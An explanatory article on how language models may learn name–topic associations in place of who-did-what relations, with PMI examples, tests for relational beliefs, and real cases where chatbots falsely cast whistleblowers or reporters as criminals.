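# Co-occurrence and relational structure in what language models believe about people

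## Names, facts and co-occurrence in a language model

A person who exposed a crime and the person who committed it appear in the same articles, near the same words. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns about both of them mostly from such text. It could learn what each person did, or it could learn only a name–topic association, which links a name to a subject (here, the crime) but leaves out the person's part in it. Many questions don't reveal which of these the model learned, but asking who was guilty does, and chatbots have answered that question wrongly about real people.

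Suppose an accountant, Mara Lind, reports her manager, Reyes, for fraud. Newspapers cover the trial, and a model trains on the coverage.

### What training rewards

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Lind" might be one token and a rarer surname three. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is next-token prediction, one form of the token prediction that *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes as a central pre-training objective. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and whether the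 text is true does not directly affect that penalty.

Suppose an article contains the words "the prosecutor's first letter came from" followed by "Lind". A model with no knowledge of the case might give that name a probability of 1 in 100,000, for a loss of about 16.6 bits. A model that has learned only that Lind and Reyes are both associated with this fraud can give each name a probability of one half, which reduces the loss to 1 bit. Learning which of the two wrote the letter can save at most that remaining bit. These figures are invented, but some imbalance of this kind is hard to avoid when two or three names are the likely candidates for a position that thousands of words could fill. Because the remaining bit recurs in every article about the case, training also favors learning the roles if the model has spare capacity, though less strongly.

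Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, attribute the problem to shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The co-occurrence of "Paris" with "France" and "capital" is a simpler pattern than the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They fine-tuned several models (trained them further on a small, specific set of texts) on invented facts, such as "the capital of Andoria is Copperton", with ten wordings for each fact. LLaMA 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, then answered every simple question correctly but only 38.8% of the questions that joined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. When the training text gave the same facts indirectly, so that no single city stood out beside the country's name, the figure rose to 92.5%. The experiment covered only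 twenty countries, and pre-training presents a well-known fact in far more settings than ten templates do.

There is also evidence that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, come to use more than co-occurrence as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) measured how well raw co-occurrence predicted the links that models formed between things in a scene and the words for them in speech to children. The transformers relied on co-occurrence early in training, but their later gains diverged from it. The LSTM, an older design, followed the co-occurrence counts more and more closely and hardly improved at the task. Linking a word to a thing is much easier than working out who reported whom, so the result shows that a transformer can learn more than co-occurrence, but not that it can learn roles.

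### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Co-occurrence is how often two words or names appear together in the same stretch of training text. Researchers choose the length of the stretch. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) counted pairs of nouns in English Wikipedia that lay within 16 nouns of each other in the same article, giving closer pairs more weight. The study of children's speech used chunks of 512 tokens.

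Raw counts favour common words, which turn up beside everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x,y) = log2[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that x and y appear together, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if they were independent. A PMI of 0 means that they appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles the ratio of p(x,y) to p(x)p(y). Church and Hanks (1990) brought the measure into language research in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Words that score high together are usually related in meaning. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts that, among verbs and their objects, "drink" scores high with "coffee" and "answer" with "telephone".

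Suppose a corpus has a million passages, with "Lind" in 200 of them and "fraud" in 5,000. We would expect the two words to appear together in one passage by chance. If they appear together in 64, their PMI is log2(64), or 6. If "Reyes" has the same counts, his PMI with "fraud" is also 6, so PMI doesn't distinguish the whistleblower from the fraudster.

The PMI between the two names doesn't help either, because it is symmetric: p(x,y) and p(x)p(y) are the same whichever name comes first. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) gives an equivalent form, p(x|y)/p(x) = p(y|x)/p(y). Finding Reyes in a passage therefore raises the chance of finding Lind by the same factor as finding Lind raises the chance of finding Reyes. If the two names were exchanged in every article, so that Reyes wrote the letter and Lind went to prison, every count in the example would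 stay the same.

Real counts would be less even. "Whistleblower" probably appears closer to Lind's name and "sentenced" closer to Reyes's, and a scheme that gives nearby words more weight would pick up some of that difference, which can be a useful clue. But the scheme only attaches labels to names and doesn't link the two people. If Lind reported Reyes in one case and stood trial herself in another, both labels would be attached to her name, and the counts wouldn't show which label belongs to which case. Counting ordered pairs of names is also of limited help, because "Lind reported Reyes" and "Reyes was reported by Lind" describe the same act with the names in opposite orders.

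Some models store almost nothing but co-occurrence statistics. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg analysed word2vec, which represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. They proved that, given long enough vectors, its training objective is best met when the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly they co-occur, minus a constant. Transformers keep traces of the same statistics, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found structure predicted from co-occurrence in both kinds of model.

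A transformer's training objective takes in more than pairs, however. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, split the log-probability of the next token exactly into a sum:

log p(next token | all earlier tokens) = log p(next token) + PMI with the previous token + PMI with the token before that, given the previous one + …

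The first term is word frequency. Each later term measures how much one token further back adds, given the nearer tokens. These conditional terms depend on word order, so unlike a symmetric count of pairs, they can carry information about roles. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to get roles right wherever the text depends on them. How much of this a real model learns is an empirical question.

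### The relational fact

A relational fact is an ordered triple, (subject, relation, object). The case above gives (Lind, reported, Reyes). Swapping the subject and object gives (Reyes, reported, Lind), which is a different claim and a false one. Lind's role in the event is the agent, who acts, and Reyes's is the patient, who is acted on. The triple doesn't depend on word order, so "Lind reported Reyes" and "Reyes was reported by Lind" express the same one. A few relations, such as "is married to", still hold when the subject and object are swapped, so they can't be used to test whether a model keeps track of roles.

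Researchers usually test such facts by turning the triple into a sentence with a blank. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the worry with "Barack Obama was born in ____". In its example, Chicago is the place that appears most often with Obama's name, so a model that relied on co-occurrence would answer "Chicago" despite the word "born".

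Many of the standard examples are facts about places, which are easier for a model to get right than facts about two people. A model that knows only that Paris is a city and France is a country can put the two in the right slots of (Paris, capital-of, France), because a country can't be the capital of a city. Lind and Reyes are both people, and either could have reported the other, so knowing what kind of thing each name refers to doesn't determine who reported whom. Separating an association from a relation therefore requires tests that keep the names and the topic fixed and vary the roles.

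### The parts of a transformer

A transformer is a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP block, and the top of the stack produces the probabilities for the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the standard account.

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every component in every layer reads from it and adds its own output:

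stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

In an article about the trial, the residual stream at "Reyes" starts with little more than the name. By the upper layers, it may also encode that he is a manager and has been accused.

An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds the weighted sum of their contents to the stream. One well-studied type, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If "Mara Lind" has already appeared and "Mara" comes up again, the head attends to "Lind", the token that followed "Mara" the first time, and makes it more likely as the next token.

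An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, these blocks often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. For instance, at the last token of "Marie Curie", a block might add a component that represents "physicist".

Attention heads cannot read from later positions (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). When the model processes "Lind" in "Lind reported Reyes", it therefore has no access to the verb, and nothing at that position can mark her as the one who reported unless earlier text has revealed it. The model can represent her role at "reported" or later, but only if an attention head carries information from her name to that position. An MLP block alone could not connect the two people.

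Researchers train probes to find out what these vectors hold. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, the internal values it computes for an input. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to tell names of people from names of organisations and places, and trained others to recover word statistics. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, their best probes accounted for 89% of the variation in log word frequency and 63% of the variation in PMI between neighbouring tokens, but only 18% of the variation in what the token two places back adds. That fits the idea that simple statistics are the easiest to read off. However, the counts came from a sample of Wikipedia, and counts of three-token sequences are sparse, so noise may partly explain the 18% figure. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it.

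A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in an internal activation. Researchers change the activation and measure how the output changes. In the most common version, activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. For example, the inputs might be "Lind reported Reyes. The accused is" and "Reyes reported Lind. The accused is". Two sentences that differ in a single feature, here who is the agent, form a minimal pair. Researchers might measure the gap between the model's scores for the two names, then calculate the effect by subtracting the gap after the patch from the gap in the original run. If the gap was 2 in favour of Reyes and becomes 1.5 in favour of Lind, the effect is 3.5, and the copied activation evidently carries something the model uses to pick out the accused. Further experiments are needed to determine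 whether that something is the role or merely which name came first.

### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

In-context knowledge is information in a model's current input, while in-weights knowledge is information stored in its parameters during training. If a user pastes an article about the Lind case into a chatbot and asks who committed the fraud, the model can work out the answer from a sentence in the article. Without the article, the relation between the person and the fraud has to come from the weights.

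A fact stored in a model's weights can conflict with one in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has an outdated fact in its weights, but a prompt can supply the new one, and the model should usually rely on the prompt. The study found that rephrasing a question or adding unrelated prose can substantially change how much a model relies on memory.

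A model can also use relational structure in its prompt but fail to store it in its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same descriptions of fictional celebrities either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the people on the test, the name always came before the description, and the model had to pick the name that matched a description from four options. It was right nearly every time with the descriptions in the prompt. After simple fine-tuning it was almost never right, well below the one in four expected from guessing, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence. So a chatbot that correctly reports Lind's role from an article in its prompt gives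 no evidence about what its weights hold.

The advantage of the prompt was smaller with nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the fact belonged to a larger body of connected facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the connected facts may make these reversals possible. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" with help from "eagles have wings", a link they describe as associative if not logical.

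## How to tell a relational belief from a name–topic association

A chatbot that names the right offender may have guessed correctly between two names. Ruling that out requires questions that a model would answer differently if it had learned the relation than if it had only associated the names with the topic. It also requires some agreement on what it means for a model to believe something about a person.

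### What "the model believes" means

Suppose a company director called Tom Hask paid bribes. Here, we say a model believes this if it would consistently answer accordingly, however the question is worded, and if some internal state causes those answers.

The part about dispositions comes from philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. On Stalnaker's version, someone who believes a claim is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the claim were true. It is unclear whether a language model has desires, and it does little besides produce text, so a narrower version is easier to apply. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses one adapted from Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs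 that claim, or text that fits it, when asked directly.

Consistency is important when testing for a relational belief. Zhang and colleagues trained a LLaMA 3 8B model on plain statements about invented countries. It could answer every simple question, but when a question such as "Which animal is Copperton famous for?" came with four animals to choose from, it was right only 58.2% of the time. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had learned something, but its answer depended on the format of the question.

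Behavioral tests alone are not enough, because a tester can try only so many wordings and the model may have memorized an answer to each. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore sets four standards for a belief-like state inside the model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence includes giving the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means the model encodes truth in the same way across subjects. Use means the model draws on the state when it produces text, which researchers can check with a causal intervention.

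Accuracy is a standard for the model's beliefs as a group, on questions it ought to be able to answer, so a particular belief can still be false. A model might hold, however the question is worded, that the whistleblower paid the bribes and the director reported them. That would be a relational belief with the roles reversed, which is a different fault from having no roles at all, even if both lead the model to make the same libelous claim.

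Stability is also a matter of degree. For each of two dozen false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents built around that claim. The models mostly stuck to plausible claims, even after a prompt warned them that their training had been false. But a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so it is hard to say what the model believed about gravity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, partly because a model readily takes a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Questions about real people should therefore be asked without a persona or a story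 around them.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists would reject the word "belief" here. According to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences. A chatbot built around such a model has little more claim to knowledge, since it doesn't inhabit the world that human speakers share. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can look inside and change what they say, but a simple chatbot can't, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" has its original use in situations like this. He accepts that it is natural to speak loosely of an agent's beliefs, and thinks less caution is needed as developers add capabilities.

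Herrmann and Levinstein answer the point about sequence prediction by arguing that we can't infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded human ancestors for reproducing, yet people keep track of the truth in many domains because doing so helped those ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of who did what because doing so helps it predict text.

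The point about sharing a world is harder to answer, but this question doesn't depend on it. Anyone who dislikes the word "belief" can ask instead whether the state that leads a model to write "Hask" is sensitive to what Hask did. This wording wouldn't change the experiments or the harm to an innocent person named in the answer.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a similar approach. They put 16 differently framed questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three domains. One domain was Werewolf, a game in which one player secretly has the role of the werewolf. They used a model's replies to some of the questions to infer a single number, its degree of belief that a certain player was the werewolf, and then used that number to predict the remaining replies. Across the three domains, the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure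 of whether the predictions put the replies in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Smolin and Wilder note that a skeptic could accept these results and still deny that the models hold beliefs. The models had the game transcript in the prompt, so the result shows that they can act on a steady view of someone's role, but not that training stores such views in the weights.

### A case where association points at the wrong person

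Take a collection of 1,000 documents. Mara Quill, an engineer who reported bribery at her firm, appears in 20 of them. Tom Hask, the director who paid the bribes, appears in 25. The word "bribery" appears in 40, and each name shares 18 documents with it. Pointwise mutual information then comes out as follows:

PMI(Quill, bribery) = log2[0.018 / (0.020 × 0.040)] = log2(22.5) ≈ 4.5 bits

PMI(Hask, bribery) = log2[0.018 / (0.025 × 0.040)] = log2(18) ≈ 4.2 bits

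Quill, the whistleblower, has a stronger association with the crime than Hask does, because only two documents mention her without mentioning bribery. Seven mention Hask without it, perhaps in connection with a merger or a charity dinner. Real whistleblowers may often be in Quill's position, if the case is the only reason anyone wrote about them.

The gap is small enough that five more unrelated articles about Quill would close it. A language model also doesn't rank names by PMI when it answers a question. A model that relied on raw counts would find 18 documents for each name and have no basis for choosing between them. But no count, raw or corrected, singles out Hask.

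### Three grades of statistic

"Association" can cover more than pairs of words, and richer statistics can answer more questions. The association just computed, between a name and a topic, is the least informative kind. A model can learn from it that Mara Quill has some connection to a bribery case, but not what the connection is.

A more detailed measure of co-occurrence counts a name, a relation word and an object together. Zhang and colleagues use a statistic of this kind to define the co-occurrence of a fact. By their definition, "France", "capital" and "Paris" co-occur if they appear together in a passage more often than "France" and "capital" do with any other city. Suppose that "pleaded" appears in 12 of the documents that contain both "Hask" and "bribery", and in 11 of those that contain both "Quill" and "bribery". The numbers are close because most reports of Hask's plea also mention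 Quill, who exposed the scheme. A model that relied on these counts would answer "Hask" when asked who pleaded guilty to bribery, but only because of a one-document difference. It might do worse when asked what became of Mara Quill, and answer that she pleaded guilty, since 55% of the documents about her contain both "pleaded" and "bribery", compared with 48% of the documents about Hask.

This grade still ignores word order. The words "Quill", "reported" and "Hask" are the same whether Quill reported Hask or Hask reported Quill. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a similar "bag-of-words" habit in arithmetic, where models sometimes treat the order of the numbers in an operation as if it made no difference, even when it does.

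Patterns that include word order carry still more information. If "Quill reported Hask" occurs nine times in the collection and "Hask reported Quill" never does, a model that has learned the pattern can tell who reported whom. The pattern must also include the grammatical construction, because a passive sentence such as "Hask was reported by Quill" names the reported person first. A separate pattern for each construction would be enough.

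| Question | Name with topic | Name, relation word and object | Order-sensitive patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scandal involved Mara Quill? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who pleaded guilty to bribery? | No; a tie, or Quill | Barely | Yes |
| Did Quill report Hask, or Hask Quill? | No | No | Yes, in familiar wordings |
| Whose evidence ended Hask's career? | No | No | Only if some article used similar words |

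The last question would reveal a relational belief. A model that has stored (Quill, reported, Hask), and has learned what tends to follow when someone reports a director for bribery, can answer it without having seen the phrase. A model with a stock of patterns needs one that fits. Enough patterns, covering enough constructions, would behave very much like a belief, so the boundary between patterns and relational beliefs is blurred, although there is a sharp one between unordered counts and anything that registers roles.

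### Five tests

Each of the tests below can go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the model has stored about the case. A useful control is to run every test twice, once from memory and once with an accurate article about the case in the prompt. A model that fails both times probably has trouble with the form of the question. If it fails only from memory, the problem is more likely to be the stored fact or the model's access to it.

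One test is to swap the two people's roles. The tester asks the model to judge "Mara Quill reported Tom Hask" and "Tom Hask reported Mara Quill", or compares the probabilities it gives them. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that reliably prefers the true one must be using more than word counts that ignore order, though it could be using a memorized phrase. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) guards against this with passives. It compares "the lawyer saved the author" with "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the meaning but changes the structure, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the structure but changes the meaning. It also uses events that either person could plausibly bring about. The equivalent precaution here is to leave out job titles, because an engineer is more likely than a director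 to be a whistleblower and the model could guess from that alone.

A model may fail the swap because it misreads the sentence or tends to agree with whatever it is told. The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. Accepting both sentences suggests an association or a tendency to agree, while consistently preferring the false one suggests that the model has learned the roles backwards.

**Changing the relation** while keeping the names and topic fixed means asking who reported the bribes, who paid them, and who went to prison. If a model gives the same name each time, a name–topic association is a good explanation. Three correct answers rule that out, but the model may still be relying on a narrower association, such as "prison" having appeared more often near "Hask". Less usual wording, such as asking who had reason to fear the investigation, makes this less likely. However, the model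 may then fail because it can't interpret the new relation or infer how it applies to the case. Some relations also fit more than one person. For example, Hask may have reported something too, such as the firm's profits.

One test is to **negate the statement**. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, so a state made of co-occurrences should respond to both in much the same way, and Zhang and colleagues found models that responded like this. Passing the test suggests that "not" changes what the model does with the fact, but the evidence is weaker when there are only two candidates. If the question is which of the two did not pay bribes, a model can correctly answer "Quill" merely by suppressing its usual answer, "Hask". True-or-false questions about each person are a stricter test.

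Failing the negation test is even harder to interpret, because current models are bad at negation in general. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, and more often when it was more confident of the original answer. Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that the models push the usual answer down and a favored alternative up, but too weakly when the usual answer has strong support. A model could therefore fail the negation test because it knows the fact well.

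*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether a negation used a prefix or the word "not", although the meaning was the same. A model may also fail a negated question because it never knew the positive fact. Kim, Koo and Lim argue in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that earlier work couldn't clearly separate this from trouble with negation itself. The remedy is to ask the question without the negation first and negate only what the model gets right, as Yoon and colleagues did.

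**Reversing the question.** If a model can say whom Mara Quill reported, it should also be able to say who reported Tom Hask. Success in both directions rules out a single memorized phrase that runs only one way, but not an association between the two names, which is symmetric and may produce either name from the other. The test should therefore compare Quill with other people linked to Hask, such as the prosecutor, the journalist who covered the trial, and a colleague who kept quiet. Failure on the reversed question doesn't show that the model lacks the relation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, attribute such failures mainly to the left-to-right order in which models learn and produce text.

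**A tester can combine the relation with a second fact.** Suppose a local orchestra's website lists Mara Quill as a cellist. The tester asks which instrument the person who reported Tom Hask plays. No article mentions Hask and a cello together, so no direct association or stored phrase links them. To answer, the model has to use the reporting to get from Hask to Quill, and then get from Quill to the cello. Quill's home town would be a poor second fact, because reports of the trial may give it, and then "Hask" and the town co-occur. *Opening the Black Box* describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last items in such a chain directly.

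A correct answer here is strong evidence of a relational belief, but a wrong one is only weak evidence against it, at least when the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models recalled each fact and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the steps. They did no better than chance when they had to answer without these steps, but succeeded if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or if one came from pre-training. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how it learned the facts.

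Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts, and it learned to combine two facts only when the second had appeared as the second step in some training example. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers pass it on to the output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look facts up, which they must do for the second step.

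Scale also matters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens barely beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years, even though the prompt contained every fact they needed. Much larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, helped by filler text after the question. A fair version of this test therefore lets a small model write out the steps.

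### The objection that the contrast is false

All of this assumes that learning a relation is different, for a model, from learning an association, and one might deny that.

1. Everything a language model knows about Quill and Hask comes from the statistics of its training text.
2. Whatever a system learns from statistics is itself a statistic, however complicated.
3. So a model's "relational fact" is only a richer kind of association, and to ask which of the two it holds is to ask a question without an answer.

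The first premise is close enough to true. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, but few of those ratings concern Mara Quill. The conclusion is also partly right, because the boundaries between the three grades of statistic blur at the top.

The second premise confuses where a state came from with what it distinguishes. Suppose two clerks read the same 1,000 documents. One tallies which words share a document, and the other lists who did what to whom. If the two names were swapped in every document that mentions both, the tally would stay the same, like the counts for Lind and Reyes, but the list would now show that Hask reported Quill. Both records come only from the text, but only the list distinguishes the two cases. It is fine to call the list "a statistic", as long as nobody concludes that the tally could distinguish them too.

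The mistake resembles the one Herrmann and Levinstein find in the claim that a model only predicts sequences. Both arguments are inferences from how training works to what it produced, which has to be checked.

Where researchers have checked, the same training objective has produced different states. Zhang and colleagues used next-token prediction to train on both plain and indirect wordings of invented facts, then undid the training a few layers at a time. After plain statements, answering simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Those changes did not help with multiple-choice questions, which depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. After indirect references, both abilities depended on the lowest third. These differences in where the changes occur and which abilities they support suggest that the two kinds of learning are distinct.

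Zhu and colleagues trained small models on sentences about invented families, then gave them prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names that had never appeared in training. With 10,000 training samples and a single paragraph template for each, the models completed 13.5% of the father–son prompts correctly. With ten templates, they completed 95%. Co-occurrence counts could not have helped, because the names had never appeared together. But each prompt contains only two names, so a model could also answer correctly by copying the first one. The result is therefore better evidence that models learn rules that apply to new people than that they learn what "father" means. Even copying the first name would be a rule about positions in a sentence, learned only from text.

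## People whose role in an event a chatbot got wrong

A real case much like Mara Quill's invented one happened in Australia. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, once worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. The company was at the center of a bribery affair that ran from 1999 to 2004. Hood's lawyers say he reported the bribes and was never charged. *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) describes how residents began telling Hood about ChatGPT's version, in which he was one of the guilty and had served time in prison.

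Few public cases come closer to an error about role alone. ChatGPT had the right man, company and scandal, but got his role wrong. The answer almost certainly came from the model's weights, because ordinary ChatGPT users had no web search at the time. The prison term may not be a separate mistake. Once a model has written that someone was guilty of bribery, next-token prediction will tend to add a prison sentence.

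In late March 2023, Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, 28 days to correct the errors or face a defamation suit. OpenAI had reportedly not replied when Prakash wrote in early April, and no court appears to have ruled on the dispute since.

### A reporter and an informant

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who spent years covering criminal trials. In 2024 he asked Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, about himself. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot described a 54-year-old man of that name who had confessed in court in a child abuse case. It also said he had escaped from a psychiatric institution and cheated widows. These descriptions fitted defendants whose trials he had reported on.

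Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, put this down to association in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). He says the words most likely to go with Bernklau's name are about the crimes Bernklau covered. Thorne has to presume that the articles were in the training data, because the companies don't disclose exactly what it contains. Even if he is right, association explains only why crime came up, not why Copilot made Bernklau the defendant rather than, say, the judge.

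One possible reason is that German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name. An article might refer to "a 54-year-old from the Calw district", and the only full name on the page might be the reporter's, in the byline. A system matching the description to a name would then have only one candidate. This is conjecture, but Copilot's answer did give an age and a district, as such an article might.

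It is also unclear whether the error came from what Copilot's model learned in training. Copilot can search the web, and it gave out Bernklau's address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home. Models seldom memorize a private person's details that well, so a search may have supplied them. If the search also returned his articles, Copilot misread the text it had retrieved.

The authorities rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person counted as the author of the claims. After an official from Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared but returned a few days later. By September 2024, Microsoft had set up an automatic reply that cleared him. As of May 2026, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported only that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had initially failed.

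James Keene's history is harder to summarize because he really was a convict. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes a summary of it by Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois. In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was then convicted, Keene's conviction was removed from his record, and Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

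Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, described him as serving life without parole. One version gave the murder of three women as the reason. The summaries appeared in response to ordinary searches, "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements.

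Neither party had to explain at this stage where the life sentence came from. Hall is the obvious candidate, since he is the suspected murderer in the story that made Keene known. If the sentence was his, the Overviews attributed it to the man who informed on him. But Keene had been in prison himself, and accurate accounts of him would also use the words "convicted", "sentence" and "FBI", so the false record is closer to his true one than in Hood's case.

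On September 14, 2026, Durkin let the suit go ahead on three of the four Overviews. The fourth, which described Keene as convicted of drug trafficking, was much closer to the truth. Google had argued that a disclaimer warned readers of possible mistakes and that they could check the linked page. Durkin replied that someone who searches for a person's net worth is looking for facts. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss takes the allegations as true, so nobody has yet proved what the Overviews contained.

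Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small specialist site, he now alleges that the life sentence reappeared in June 2026 and that an Overview in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Another Overview allegedly listed a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons, which is roughly right about his role but wrong about the details. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

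### Wrong people and invented crimes

A system has to identify a person correctly before it can give them the right role. Google's AI answers failed to do this in two German cases in 2026. One concerned a doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the case, describes a search for his name together with "Freistellung", a release from duties. AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes its own answers, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases that all concerned another former university professor.

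The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter also failed. On September 24 the regional court in Aachen issued an interim order banning the three versions of the text he had challenged.

The other case concerned companies, so it isn't evidence about people, but the court examined the sources unusually closely. In LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court considered AI Overviews about a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. A search for the name of the publisher's online shop with "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an answer that began with "yes". The answer tied the publisher to other firms and claimed that the publisher often changed its name to avoid identification. The court found that none of the linked pages made this connection. The first source cited, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention the publishers.

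Google pointed out that the publishers had received real complaints about subscriptions and customer service. The Overview may therefore have combined complaints about one firm with an alleged scam by another, an error that is harder to spot than a story with no basis. On May 28 the court granted most of the injunction. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and considers the court's theory of liability the new part of the case. That theory treats the Overview as Google's own statement. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the case was still on appeal in June.

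Both German searches put a name directly beside an accusation. In Munich, the user didn't have to think of the accusation, because Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" after the shop's name. If a system searches for material on both terms and finds plenty about the accusation but little connecting it to the name, it can easily make the connection itself. The two terms don't have to appear together anywhere in the training text, because they already appear together in the query.

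Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public connection to any crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, reports that ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder a third, and sentenced to 21 years. It got his home town and number of sons right. The murders never happened, so ChatGPT could not have confused him with the real killer. A 21-year sentence is plausible in Norway, where it is the usual maximum, which suggests that the model was filling in a familiar kind of story.

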